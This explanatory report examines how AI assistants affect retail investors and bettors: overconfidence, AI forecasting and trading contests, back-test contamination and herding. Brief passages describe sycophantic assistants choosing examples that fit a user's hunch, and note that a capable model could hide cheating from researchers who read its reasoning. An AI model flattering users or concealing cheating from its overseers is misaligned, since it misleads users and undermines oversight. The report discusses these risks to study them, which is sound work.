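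The median participant had been betting $153 a week. At the average loss rate, that amounts to an unexpected loss of about $600 a year.

About 9% of participants were too pessimistic about their returns, while 10% overestimated them by more than 20 cents per dollar. People who bet heavily on *parlays*, the combined bets that FanDuel's chatbot helps customers build, made the biggest errors. They overestimated their returns by 18 cents per dollar more than people who placed few parlays. Their returns were much lower than other bettors' returns, but they predicted only slightly lower ones. The study doesn't establish whether parlays confuse people or attract people who are already confused.

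Brown and colleagues paid some participants for accurate predictions, but this did not change the answers. Participants also did not exaggerate when asked similar questions about their past results, so boasting or misreading the question probably doesn't explain their optimism. The sample was 96% male and unusually rich and well educated. On standard questionnaires, participants showed fewer signs of bias than weekly sports bettors in general, so the typical frequent bettor may be even more overoptimistic.

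Betting can still have value to them. Four in five said it made watching sport more fun, and 39% gave winning money on average as a reason for betting. Someone can reasonably pay $600 a year for entertainment, but someone who thinks it is free will probably bet too much. Brown and colleagues also measured self-control problems, by finding out how much participants would pay to make themselves bet less. These problems amounted to only 0.7 cents per dollar bet, about a tenth of the error in expected returns.

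### Why experience teaches so little

Even experienced bettors like these, who placed a median of 17.5 bets a week, can have trouble learning from their results, partly because of luck. It takes roughly 1,750 bets to tell with reasonable confidence whether someone is picking by coin flip or winning the 52.4% needed to break even, which is nearly two years at that rate. Parlays take longer, because they rarely pay and a single big win can cover many losses.

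Most of these bettors were right about their past results, so when Brown and colleagues showed half of them a summary of those results, the average forecast did not fall. According to Stanford IFDM's *Sports Betting's Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling* (2026), a policy brief on the experiment, "they just thought the future would be different." This doesn't fit the popular explanation that people remember their wins and forget their losses. The bettors may have put their wins down to skill and their losses down to bad luck, which Brown and colleagues think is consistent with their data but did not test.

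Investors can also misread their results because they choose when to sell. Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026), in *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, argue that people judge their ability by the gains and losses on what they have sold, and neglect what they still hold. Suppose an investor puts $1,000 into each of ten stocks. Five rise by 10% and five fall by 20%. If she sells only the five that rose, every sale has made money, $500 in total, but she is down $500 overall. Gödker and colleagues found that people who sold at a gain more often were more overconfident, both among customers of a Dutch bank and in experiments. In the experiments, they also went on to take more risk.

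Other people's experience is misleading too, since losers tend to quit. Imagine 1,000 people who each place 100 coin-flip bets at standard odds. About 310 of them will be ahead. If the rest quit betting and leave their online forum, a newcomer will meet only winners there. About 95 of those winners will come out ahead again over their next 100 bets and look like experts, although they have no skill.

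### How an assistant could raise confidence

An assistant can give people new reasons for a trade they would otherwise have doubted, and those reasons may be well written but poorly founded. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave 1,000 invented client profiles to four OpenAI models and asked each for a portfolio and an explanation. In most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance largely determined the recommendation, and income hardly mattered. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, weighted the client's details more evenly. Ross and Lo could detect the pattern only by comparing many answers. A user who gets one fluent answer that mentions their age, income and plans can't easily tell that most of these details made little difference.

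*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports on an experiment, published in Harvard Business Review, with over 300 managers and executives. Those who consulted ChatGPT made more optimistic, more overconfident and less accurate share price forecasts than those who talked to their peers. Part of that gap may have come from peers who voiced doubts, so the experiment doesn't cleanly measure how ChatGPT affects someone who would otherwise have decided alone.

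Assistants may also agree too readily with users. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains why this can mislead even a perfectly logical person. Suppose a trader suspects that a certain price pattern usually comes before a rise, and asks for examples. A neutral assistant would pick past cases at random, including failures, while a *sycophantic* one, which tells users what they want to hear, would pick cases that fit the idea.

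A trader who takes the cases an assistant shows him for a fair sample can become far too confident. If he starts out thinking the pattern is equally likely to work 80% of the time or to be useless and work 50% of the time, each success multiplies the odds of the first possibility by 1.6 (0.8 divided by 0.5). After five successes the odds are more than 10 to 1, and he is 91% sure that the pattern works 80% of the time. But the assistant chose the five cases because they were successes, so they should not have changed his mind at all.

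In the paper's experiment, people used a chatbot to help them work out a hidden rule behind number sequences. Ordinary GPT and a version told to be sycophantic both made people less likely to find the rule and more confident in their answers. People did better when they saw random sequences that obeyed the rule, since some of these contradicted their guesses. Markets give much less clear feedback than a number puzzle with a correct answer, so the same effect could be harder to notice there.

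Chatbots don't always give in to an eager investor, though. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) tested seven models in 3,360 conversations about legitimate, risky and fraudulent investments. The models did not weaken their fraud warnings when the investor was keen, and if anything warned slightly more. But a promise of 40% a year with no risk is an obvious danger sign. Overpriced options and parlays are legal, and an assistant could help with either without any sign of a scam.

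Setting a strategy may make users feel more in control. Moore and Healy note that people overestimate their control most when they have little of it. Robinhood's customers can name an agent, choose its model and write its instructions, but none of these decisions affects where prices go. *Strategic Complexity and Behavioral Distortion* (2025) introduces a related term, "perceived cognitive assistance", for a person's belief that AI has made them capable of complex trading, whether or not it has. The idea is plausible but still needs testing, since the article offers a theory and a research plan without data.

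### AI use and self-assessed skill

Most research on whether AI makes people worse at judging their own ability comes from outside finance. Koch's review of this work, *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), concludes that AI often improves what people produce while making them worse at judging their own skill, and that it narrows the difference in confidence between skilled and unskilled people. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports small to moderate declines in self-monitoring and accuracy of judgement among people who routinely hand work to AI and seldom check themselves.

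AI assistance doesn't always make people overconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a learning experiment with 704 people, participants predicted their scores on a final test. Those who had studied without AI underestimated their scores by 0.9 questions on average, and those who had used an ordinary AI assistant by 0.5. The differences between the study's five groups were small enough to be chance, and no group was overconfident on average. But unlike students who sit a test, a trader who uses an assistant for every decision may never find out how well they do without it.

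### How an assistant could lower confidence

Before a customer buys a weekly option, an assistant could mention that about 88% of individual options traders in India lost money in a year, make the best case against the trade, or compare the returns on the customer's last 50 trades with those of an index fund.

The evidence above gives mixed support for these ideas. The number puzzle suggests that people benefit from seeing cases that contradict them. But showing bettors their past returns had little effect on their forecasts, which moved by only about 0.09 cents for each extra cent per dollar of good or bad news. An assistant that only displays past losses would probably have little effect too. Explaining why next month is likely to resemble last month might work better, though Brown and colleagues did not test this.

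The people who most need correcting may be the least willing to accept advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) gave people recommendations for their pension portfolios and measured how far they moved their portfolios towards the recommendations. Investors who overrated their own portfolios closed about 14% of the gap between the two, compared with 26% for everyone else. It is unclear whether overconfidence caused the difference, because some people may have rejected the advice first and then overrated their own portfolio to justify it.

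Another approach is to change a habit that contributes to the overconfidence: selling winners and holding on to losers. *Can Generative AI help Investors Avoid the Disposition Effect?* is a registered trial that randomly assigns people to three groups to test whether ChatGPT can stop them from doing this. If Gödker and colleagues are right, an assistant that broke the habit would also help investors judge their ability more accurately.

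### Telling good advice from bad

Overconfidence would matter less if users could recognise a bad assistant and stop using it. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested this with 60 people recruited through a university. Each played an investor with set preferences, such as a cautious person who wants regular dividends. A chatbot interviewed them about what they wanted and then discussed four shares with them, one at a time. The participants then ranked the shares, and the researchers scored how closely each ranking matched a financial expert's, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (exactly reversed).

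Participants' rankings scored 0.31 with a chatbot that used the interview and 0.11 with one that ignored it. The result depended heavily on how well the interview had gone. The score was 0.48 when the chatbot had understood more than half of the investor's preferences. When it hadn't, the score fell to −0.23, which means participants tended to favour the less suitable shares.

Participants hardly noticed the difference. They rated both chatbots' knowledge of the shares at 5.69 out of 7 and rated the two similarly for trust and overall satisfaction. But they thought the personalised chatbot provided more of the knowledge they needed.

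In a separate comparison, participants were more willing to use an outgoing, agreeable chatbot than a reserved, careful one (5.5 against 4.9), but their rankings were worse with the outgoing one (0.12 against 0.26). A company that chose the chatbot its customers preferred would choose the one that led to worse rankings.

These results are suggestive at best. Each comparison involved only about 30 people, so the gap between 0.12 and 0.26 and the lack of any clear difference in trust could both be due to chance. The participants were playing a role and had no money at stake. The chatbots ran on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model far weaker than those in today's products. A stronger model should misunderstand its users less often, but its mistakes would probably sound just as convincing, and users would still need to know enough about investing to catch them.

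### Gains that users report

Many users believe AI has already helped them invest better. Investing.com's *Nearly Two-Thirds Of Retail Investors Now Use AI To Inform Investment Decisions* (2026) reports a March survey of 938 American investors, 62% of whom had used AI to help with investment decisions. Of those users, 65% said it had improved their performance, 17% significantly and 48% somewhat.

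Investing.com sells AI tools for investors and drew the sample from its own users, so people who had lost money and given up were less likely to take part. A more basic problem, which even a perfectly representative survey would have, is that users can't know whether AI helped unless they know how they would have done without it. They can't get that from memory, even if they recall their actual results fairly well, as the bettors in Brown and colleagues' study did.

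Luck alone would produce many satisfied customers. Even if the AI had no effect, about half of users would do better in the year after they started using it than in the year before, and some of them would credit the AI. More than half would do better if the market rose faster in the second year.

People also misjudge AI's benefits on tasks where those benefits are much easier to see. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected to use AI on 33% of a set of tasks, but people given the choice used it on 47%, with no sign that it saved time or effort. Users who can't tell whether AI has sped up a simple task are unlikely to detect its effect on a volatile portfolio.

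The 65% could still be right. Some users may have given up bad habits, and 15% of respondents named less emotional decisions and better discipline as an advantage of AI. But an investor could truthfully say that AI had improved their performance and still trail an index fund.

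## Whether the assistant's information gives users an edge

An assistant can help users earn back their trading costs only if it gives them information that market prices don't already reflect. AI models summarise financial documents well, and the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as human experts. Yet most models that researchers have let trade or bet on their own have lost money. Users can lose money even on an accurate forecast, because it has to be better than the market's by enough to cover the cost of the trade.

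### From a good summary to a profitable trade

Suppose an event contract pays $1 if a central bank cuts interest rates next month, and costs 60 cents plus a 2-cent fee. The buyer makes money on average only if the true chance of a cut is above 62%. If the chance is 65%, for example, the expected profit is 3 cents per contract. But if an assistant summarises the bank's latest statement correctly and correctly estimates the chance of a cut at 60%, a user who buys the contract still loses 2 cents on average.

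A "no" contract, which bets against the cut, costs 40 cents plus the fee, so it is worth buying only if the chance of a cut is below 58%. If the chance is between 58% and 62%, neither bet is worth making, so a good assistant would often recommend not trading.

Even users who are on the right side of the price can lose money if they overestimate their advantage. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, give a formula for how fast a bettor's money grows under the Kelly criterion, which sets the stake according to the bettor's own forecast. Before fees, the growth rate per bet is:

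growth = D(truth, price) − D(truth, forecast)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Money grows only if the forecast is closer to the truth than the price is. A bettor who wins 55% of bets at standard odds but believes he wins 60% will lose money if he sizes his bets by the Kelly formula, because the 52.4% chance implied by the odds is closer to 55% than his forecast is.

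AI summaries help people forecast. The evidence comes from earnings calls, in which a company's executives discuss its results with analysts. LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* describes a December 2024 paper by Alex Kim and four co-authors. They had ChatGPT-4o write two summaries of each call, one for people with little financial knowledge and one for people with college-level knowledge and some investing experience. Participants were randomly given either a summary or the raw transcript. They then predicted whether the company's earnings would rise or fall the next year, and divided an imaginary $1,000 between two similar companies and cash.

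Compared with raw transcripts, summaries that matched the reader's knowledge made earnings forecasts 18% more accurate for sophisticated participants and 7% more accurate for the others.

A summary of an earnings call gives users an advantage over people who have to work through a long transcript by themselves. But professional investors also read these calls, usually within minutes, and their trades move the share price. If a user learns from a summary that profits will probably rise next year, the share price may already reflect that.

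### AI forecasters against experts and prices

AI forecasters caught up with human experts in about a year. Metaculus, a website where people compete to predict events, runs contests between professional forecasters and AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. On the site's scoring scale, the professionals led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in the spring of 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The last gap is so small that we can learn almost nothing from it about which team is better.

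Other contests have had similar results. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably caught up with skilled forecasters on its test, ForecastBench. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had argued that AI models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander judges that AI now equals or beats top humans on standard questions. The best AI forecasters are mostly specialised systems that guide a model through a long research process, and he estimates that ordinary ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

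The choice of bot still matters a lot. In the Metaculus summer contest, a combined team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, a slightly worse result than the ten best bots got two years earlier. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A user who picks an assistant because it comes with a brokerage account has no particular reason to expect it to be one of the best.

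These contests mostly compare AI with people, but a trader has to beat the market price. Crane and Strumpf tested well-known poll-based forecasts by that standard over the last month of the 2024 presidential campaign. They calculated the results for a hypothetical trader who compared a forecast with Kalshi's price each day and bought one contract on the side that the forecast favoured more than the market did. Before fees, this trader would have lost 92 cents of every dollar staked by following Silver Bulletin or FiveThirtyEight, and the whole dollar by following The Economist.

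The forecasts put Donald Trump's chances at 50–51%, while Kalshi's price averaged about 57%. The trader therefore bought Kamala Harris contracts at roughly 43 cents nearly every day, and all of them expired worthless. These purchases were in effect one bet repeated for a month. A Harris win would have more than doubled the trader's money, so the loss doesn't prove that the forecasts were useless. But anyone who thought a respected forecast was enough to beat the market took a large risk without knowing it.

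Market prices contain errors that a good assistant could exploit. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket with the outcomes. Sports prices on Kalshi were close to accurate in the last two days before the result, but political prices tended to be too close to 50%. A political contract that cost 70 cents a week before the result had roughly an 83% chance of paying out.

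An assistant that had known this could have recommended contracts with an expected profit of 13 cents each, before fees. But the pattern may not last. There are few political contracts, and many depend on the same election, so thousands of trades can reflect a few unexpected results. And if enough traders learned of the pattern, they would bid up the price.

Some people may already be making large profits with AI. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) mentions a start-up founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another who said their system was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes both. Someone who makes only fair bets has about a one in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million before going broke, so any particular person is unlikely to do it by luck. But among several hundred thousand such gamblers, a few would,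 and founders whose bots lost money have less reason to mention them.

Even if both founders are right, ordinary users may not get the same advantage. A company whose system can make millions from $35 has a strong reason to trade with it privately. Selling it to thousands of subscribers for a few dollars a month would bring in less and help its competitors.

### Models that trade and bet alone

Several groups have tested models by giving them money and letting them make every decision. Developers have since released newer versions of most of these models, so the results mainly show what AI could do in late 2025 and early 2026.

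The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the American company Nof1. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) describes its two seasons. In the first, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency perpetual futures, with leverage of up to 20 times. It supplied them with prices and orders but no news. In the second, which Nof1 called season 1.5, eight models traded tokens that track American technology shares. Each model traded under four sets of rules, including one with strict limits on losses and one that gave it its rivals' results.

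HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes a similar experiment, Agentic Trader, in which ten models traded mainly currencies. KellyBench, built by the company General Reasoning, simulates football betting. Grady and colleagues gave five models decades of match results, player statistics and past odds, and had each one bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season five times. The models wrote their own prediction software and received new results after each match day.

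| Test | What the models traded | Period | Returns | Runs that made money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | Cryptocurrency futures, $10,000 per model | 17 days in October and November 2025 | +22% to −63% | 2 of 6 | Sina |
| Alpha Arena, season 1.5 | Tokens tracking technology shares, $10,000 per run | November to early December 2025 | About −33% overall | 6 of 32 | Sina |
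| Agentic Trader | Currencies, a share index and precious metals, $100,000 per model | Six weeks from April 2026 | +9.9% to −15.1% | Not given | HKU Business School |
| KellyBench | Simulated football bets, £100,000 per run | 2023–24 season | −7.9% to −89.6%, averaged by model | 3 of 25 | Grady and colleagues |

Some of these figures are uncertain. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* also reports that GPT-5 lost 63% in the first Alpha Arena season, but the final balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* imply a 59% loss. The gap is larger for some other models. All three sources report that only Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek made money.

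A win in one of these contests is weak evidence that a model will do well in the next. Qwen won the first season with 43 trades, while Google's Gemini made 238 and lost over half its money. In one part of season 1.5, Qwen made 1,418 trades, while the eventual winner, Grok 4.20, made 158 under the same instructions. Grok gained 35% in that part but 12% across all four sets of rules. DeepSeek came second in the first Alpha Arena season and last in Agentic Trader, though the model version and the market were different.

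Sina also cites the research group Flat Circle, which compared 11 such contests and found that the typical model made money in only two. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, concluded that models are good at gathering and summarising information but bad at timing trades and deciding how much to risk. Nof1 also found that small changes in how instructions were worded could sharply change how often a model traded and which way it bet, which is worrying for people who type their own instructions into a broker's app.

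Neither Alpha Arena nor Agentic Trader included a simple comparison, such as buying and holding the same assets, so it is hard to judge the winners. Whether a gain of 2% or 22% is a good result depends on how much Bitcoin, for example, rose or fell over the same period. The losses of around 60% are easier to judge, because users could have avoided them by keeping their money in cash.

KellyBench has a better comparison, because bookmakers' odds are forecasts too. All five models predicted the matches they bet on less accurately than the odds did, and the odds also included a margin of about 5.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost the least. In one run it concluded that it could not beat the market and bet pennies for the rest of the season, which is about the best a bettor without an edge can do. Six of the 25 runs ended with no money.

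Many of the losses came from carelessness rather than the difficulty of predicting football. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct formula for sizing its bets but never managed to use it, and in one run it accidentally staked about £114,000, or 98% of its money, on a match between Burnley and Luton. Luton had not played in the top division since 1992, so the league data did not cover them, and almost none of the runs had a general way to handle newly promoted teams. Runs that kept updating their predictions during the season lost 11% on average, compared with 70% for runs that never updated them.

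Newer models may well avoid such mistakes. Grady and colleagues drew up a marking scheme for the models' strategies with advice from people who had worked at betting funds. Even the most sophisticated model, Claude Opus 4.6, earned only 26.5% of the available marks. Its returns improved when the researchers let it see the marking scheme, but access to more than 30 research papers didn't help. Avoiding blunders would reduce the losses, but making a profit would still require better predictions than the bookmakers'.

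### Back-tests and remembered results

KellyBench is a *back-test*, a trial of a strategy on past events. A researcher can replay a whole season quickly this way, but a language model may have read the results during its training. In one KellyBench run, GPT-5.4 wrote in its reasoning that it knew Manchester City had beaten Burnley 3–0, but decided to follow its statistical model anyway.

Memorizing even a few past outcomes can make a model appear to have a large edge when it has none. Suppose a model has no forecasting skill but has memorized the outcomes of 10 out of 100 past contracts, each of which cost 50 cents. It gets those 10 right and half of the other 90, for 55 wins. That's a 10% profit before fees, all of which would disappear in live trading.

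A model can benefit from hindsight without remembering individual results. The 2023–24 season was unusually high-scoring, with 3.28 goals per match against a historical average of 2.67, and had only 82 draws, when about 97 would be normal. A model that had learned this general pattern could build a prediction method that underrates draws but looks reasonable to anyone who reads the code. Share picking has the same problem. A model trained on text from 2025 could favour Nvidia in a back-test that starts in 2022 without remembering daily prices.

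Grady and colleagues blocked the models' internet access, told them to follow fixed rules instead of intuition, and threatened to disqualify any that didn't. They then read the models' reasoning and found no sign of cheating, but they admit that a more capable model could hide its cheating.

Contamination of this kind usually makes a model look better than it is. The losses in KellyBench are therefore fairly convincing, since they occurred despite a possible unfair advantage. A profitable back-test from a seller is much weaker evidence, particularly if it covers a period before the model's training ended.

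Back-tests also mislead when people try many strategies and report only the ones that did well. Anyone who tries 100 worthless strategies on the same data can expect about five to pass a standard 5% significance test. Most of the models in KellyBench ran quick back-tests before the season, and many of these showed a profit that disappeared once betting began. In seven of the 25 runs, the model accidentally included match results in the data it used to predict them.

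The simplest remedy is to record a model's choices before anyone knows the outcome. This kind of live test avoids both problems, but it can take years to produce a clear answer.

### Live share portfolios

*AI managed household portfolios*, a preliminary report, describes a live test that began in August 2025. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI tried to choose shares that would beat a market index. Over six months, their choices beat the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by 1.7 percentage points. But when each share was compared with others of similar size, valuation and recent performance, the lead shrank to 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

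The models had mostly bought large technology shares that had recently done well. An investor could have bought the same type of share through a cheap fund. By default, the models also chose portfolios that tended to move about 1.6 times as much as the market, so these portfolios would beat a rising index even if the models had no skill.

Trading costs would have further reduced returns for users who asked for active management. ChatGPT replaced about 3% of its portfolio each day, or roughly 8 times the whole account in a year, and Claude replaced about 9% a day, or roughly 23 times the account. If each round trip cost 0.3%, a year of trading would cost about 2.4% of the account with ChatGPT and 7% with Claude.

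The public can already invest in portfolios like these. *Retail Investors Put $27 Million Into Claude Trading Portfolio After 19% Gain* (Sikder, 2026) describes one that customers can copy through an app called Autopilot. The portfolio started in March 2026 with $50,000 and had gained 19.0% by August 4, compared with 12.2% for the S&P 500. By September 4, the gain was 31.1% and customers had about $49.4 million in it.

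Those returns are impressive, but they don't test Claude alone, because Claude supplied research and ideas while the finance professor Alejandro Lopez-Lira and his team set the strategy, decided how much risk to take and controlled the investing. Anthropic wasn't involved. Sikder gives no index figure for September, so it's unclear how much of the 31.1% came from a rising market. The portfolio gained about 10% in the month after August 4 alone, so it could probably lose value just as quickly.

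Most customers will also have earned less than 31.1%, because they joined later. About $27 million had come in by early August. Even with a 10% gain, that would have grown to only about $30 million by September 4, so roughly $20 million probably arrived in the last month.

### How long it takes to rule out luck

A simple formula uses an investor's *information ratio*, or IR, to give the time needed to tell skill from luck. The IR is the average amount by which the investor beats the index each year, divided by the volatility of that amount, meaning how much it typically varies from year to year. Someone who beats the index by 4 percentage points a year on average, with a typical variation of 8 points, has an IR of 0.5.

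Luck tends to even out over time. After T years, the typical error in the average is the yearly volatility divided by the square root of T. Statisticians usually want a result to be about twice its typical error before they rule out chance. For that, the yearly advantage has to be at least 2 × volatility ÷ √T, and rearranging gives:

T = (2 / IR)²

An IR of 0.5 therefore requires 16 years. An IR of 1, which is very good, requires four years, and an IR of 0.25 requires 64. These figures are optimistic because bad luck can hide skill. An investor with a true IR of 0.5 has only about a 50% chance of passing the test after 16 years.

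After about five months, the Claude portfolio was 6.8 points ahead of the index. To pass the test that quickly, it would need an information ratio of about 3. If its lead over the index typically varies by 15 points a year, it would vary by nearly 10 points over five months. A portfolio picked without skill would then be at least 6.8 points ahead about a quarter of the time.

Autopilot also offers several such portfolios. According to Sikder, nearly 52,000 investors had put about $200 million into seven of them by July, including one based on DeepSeek that had gained 89.1% since February 2025. If a company runs seven unskilled portfolios with independent results, there is about a 16% chance that at least one passes the test by luck, and customers and journalists are most likely to hear about that one.

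AI makes this harder, because developers replace their models every few months. By the time a portfolio has a 16-year record, dozens of models will have made its decisions, and the record will be weak evidence of how well the latest one performs.

Traders who make many unrelated bets can find out faster whether they have an edge. In the interest-rate example, the buyer pays 62 cents including the fee, so if the true chance is 65%, the average profit is 3 cents. The result of each contract varies by about 48 cents, so it takes around 1,000 contracts on separate events to rule out luck. A bot on a busy prediction market could reach that number within weeks, while someone who follows an assistant's tips twice a week would need nearly ten years.

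### When everyone has the same assistant

In a market where one trader's gain is another's loss, a tool can't give everybody an advantage. Even a real edge can disappear when too many people use it. Suppose an assistant tells 10,000 users at once that the 60-cent contract has a 65% chance of paying. The first few buy at 60 cents and expect to make 3 cents each after the fee. Their orders push the price up, and at 63 cents the expected profit is zero. Anyone who pays 64 cents loses a cent on average, even though the forecast was right.

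How soon users of the same assistant trade away their own edge depends on the size of the market. The $200 million in Autopilot's AI portfolios is far too little to move the share price of a company like Nvidia for long. The 24 House of Representatives races where a poll-based forecast beat Kalshi's prices attracted less than $250,000 in total, so a few dozen determined users of the same assistant could have removed the opportunity.

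The models' choices overlap a lot. In *AI managed household portfolios*, chip companies made up 41% of the models' portfolios on average, and ChatGPT put 18–20% of the money into Nvidia alone. Gemini typically held shares in only four or five companies. The models favoured companies with nearly ten times as many news articles as the average listed company. Such widely reported news is the most likely to be reflected in share prices already.

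*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) tests for signs of AI-driven herding in American shares by comparing trading during 21 unexpected ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Retail investors made 6.3% fewer trades while ChatGPT was down, which suggests that a fair number used it to trade. Share prices also moved together less. The largest common pattern explained 11.4% of price movements across the market during outages, compared with 17.0% at normal times.

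Retail selling looked less sensible when ChatGPT was working than during outages. Prices tended to fall for a few minutes after heavy selling and then recover over the next few days, as one would expect if people had overreacted. Volatility was also higher and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider, so traders probably paid slightly more.

The outages are a natural experiment, since investors didn't choose when they happened. But the data didn't include individual account records or what anyone asked ChatGPT. Several of the estimates behind the overreaction finding are only weakly significant, and the pattern was much less clear for buying than for selling.

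Simulated markets show how such herding could develop when the traders are AI models. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) had groups of six models repeatedly predict the price of an imaginary asset. They set each period's price by adding a dividend of 3 to the average prediction and dividing the total by 1.05. If every model predicts 60, which is what the asset is worth, the price is 60. But if every model predicts 100, the price is about 98, so a shared mistake produces a price close to the mistaken prediction.

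Some of the 15 models tested kept the price near 60, while others created bubbles in which it rose above 300. When different models traded together, the same set-up could produce a calm market in one run and repeated bubbles in another. Advanced models that would have kept the price steady by themselves began to follow trends when the other models did. This sometimes earned them more money at the expense of the simpler models, and it could make prices more volatile. A retail user with a basic assistant might lose money to more advanced models in the same way.

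AI traders can also share their users' bad habits. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) put 14 leading models into a simulated share market and found that the models tended to sell shares that had risen and hold on to those that had fallen. The models also expected recent price movements to continue. They probably learned these habits from text written by people who have them. An assistant could therefore repeat the habits an investor hopes it will correct.

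Unlike people, models change their behaviour when someone rewrites their instructions. Ouyang and Sui made bubbles considerably smaller by telling the models to avoid particular biases, and larger by encouraging those biases. A broker could presumably change its own assistant's instructions in the same way. Neither simulation included human professionals, who would have a reason to sell when the price rose far above the asset's value, so real markets may be more stable.

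### Whether AI narrows the gap with institutions

*ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes a study of earnings calls by the accounting professor Xiumin Martin and three co-authors, who argue that AI helps retail investors compete. Large institutions have long used software to analyse call transcripts, which average about 7,000 words, and now anyone can ask a free chatbot to do it.

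Martin and her co-authors had ChatGPT rate the tone of 19 years of earnings calls and checked whether different groups of investors had traded in line with the ratings. Short sellers, who profit when a share falls and tend to be sophisticated, had traded this way long before ChatGPT existed. Retail investors began to do so almost immediately after its release in November 2022, and the effect nearly disappeared during outages. ChatGPT's ratings also predicted later share returns better than those of FinBERT, an older AI tool that many institutions use.

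This is good evidence that ChatGPT changed how retail investors trade and pointed them towards useful information, but not that they made more money. Trading in the same direction as a short seller helps only if the trade is early enough, and institutions can use software to read a call and place an order before most people have pasted the transcript into a chatbot.

He's study also relied on ChatGPT outages but reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The two studies may be more compatible than they look. Martin and her co-authors concentrated on earnings calls, where ChatGPT saves people the work of reading a long document full of new facts. In He's data, the signs of overreaction were weaker for companies with a lot of recent news. ChatGPT may therefore help investors who give it something substantial to read, and do more harm when they simply ask what to buy or sell.

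The advantage may not last either. Prices will adjust to the information faster as more retail investors use the same tools, and institutions can pay for better data and stronger systems. Martin thinks the gap between retail investors and institutions could shrink or grow.

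## How assistants change the amount people trade, and who is paid for it

An assistant that gives its users no edge affects their results mainly by changing how much they trade. There is decent evidence that chatbots and app features increase trading, though very little of it covers agents. Many firms that offer assistants earn more when their customers trade more.

### From an idea to an order

A trade usually takes five steps. A customer might see that a chip company's shares have fallen 8% (notice), read about why (research), conclude that other investors have overreacted (decide), fill in an order for $500 of shares (enter) and tap to submit it (confirm). Every step takes time and gives the customer a chance to lose interest or think again.

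Brokers used to leave trading ideas mostly to other people. On its July earnings call, Robinhood (2026) told investors that customers have typically found their ideas elsewhere and come to the app to place the order. Its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, now wants the company to help with "idea generation" through Robinhood Social, a feed where customers can see each other's verified trades. An assistant that summarises the morning's price movements can also give customers trading ideas, because it draws attention to shares they weren't thinking about.

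Chatbots save the most time on research, and they make deciding easier when they suggest a trade. Some, like Robinhood's Cortex, also fill in the order for the customer to confirm.

An agent enters orders for the user, and it also removes the confirmation step if the user has switched approvals off. It can take over some or all of the other three steps, depending on the instruction. Even a simple standing order removes the chance to think again. If a stock drops 2% on 25 days in a year, an agent told once to buy $100 each time will spend $2,500.

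Robinhood lets users limit how much an agent can trade at a time, according to Roberts. This protects against a single large mistaken order but does little to limit frequent trading. An agent with a limit of $100 per order could still trade $5,000 in a day by placing 50 orders. A monthly limit on turnover would do more to control costs.

Faster research can increase or reduce trading, because it lets people consider more ideas but also helps them reject bad ones. For example, an investor might research ten shares a month and buy two. With an assistant, she researches 40 and buys one in ten. She now makes four purchases a month instead of two, although she rejects a larger proportion of her ideas. If she had still researched only ten shares, she would have made one purchase.

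### What people ask for

Records of customers' questions suggest that people mostly use chatbots for research. In *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information*, Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024) analysed over 40,000 questions that customers of the American broker Public had asked its chatbot, Alpha. Customers most often wanted it to explain or interpret something, such as how healthy a company's profit margins were. They also often asked for lists of shares that met certain conditions, such as strong recent results, which is closer to looking for something to buy.

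Blankespoor and colleagues also surveyed 2,175 retail investors, about half of them Public customers. About 47% had used generative AI for investing, but 41% of them did so rarely and only 32% at least once a week. Investors with more financial education used it for a wider range of tasks, including calculations and comparing companies. These findings predate the agents that brokers launched in 2026.

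*How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a much larger set of questions: 1.7 million share-related queries to one of China's biggest AI platforms in the first half of 2024. *Interpreting the Stock Market Depends on How Well You Interact*, an HEC Paris article by two of the co-authors, breaks the queries down into categories, which can overlap. About 78% asked the chatbot to connect facts, for instance to explain why profits had fallen or to compare two firms. About 45% asked for particular information, and 39% were broad questions, such as about market conditions. Only 3% asked for a summary, the task for which the evidence of benefit is probably strongest.

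Users' questions became more specific over time. Users were more likely to ask about a measure such as return on equity (a company's profit relative to its shareholders' money) if early answers had mentioned it. They may have been learning financial analysis from the chatbot, or just picking up its vocabulary. The study has no evidence that they became better investors.

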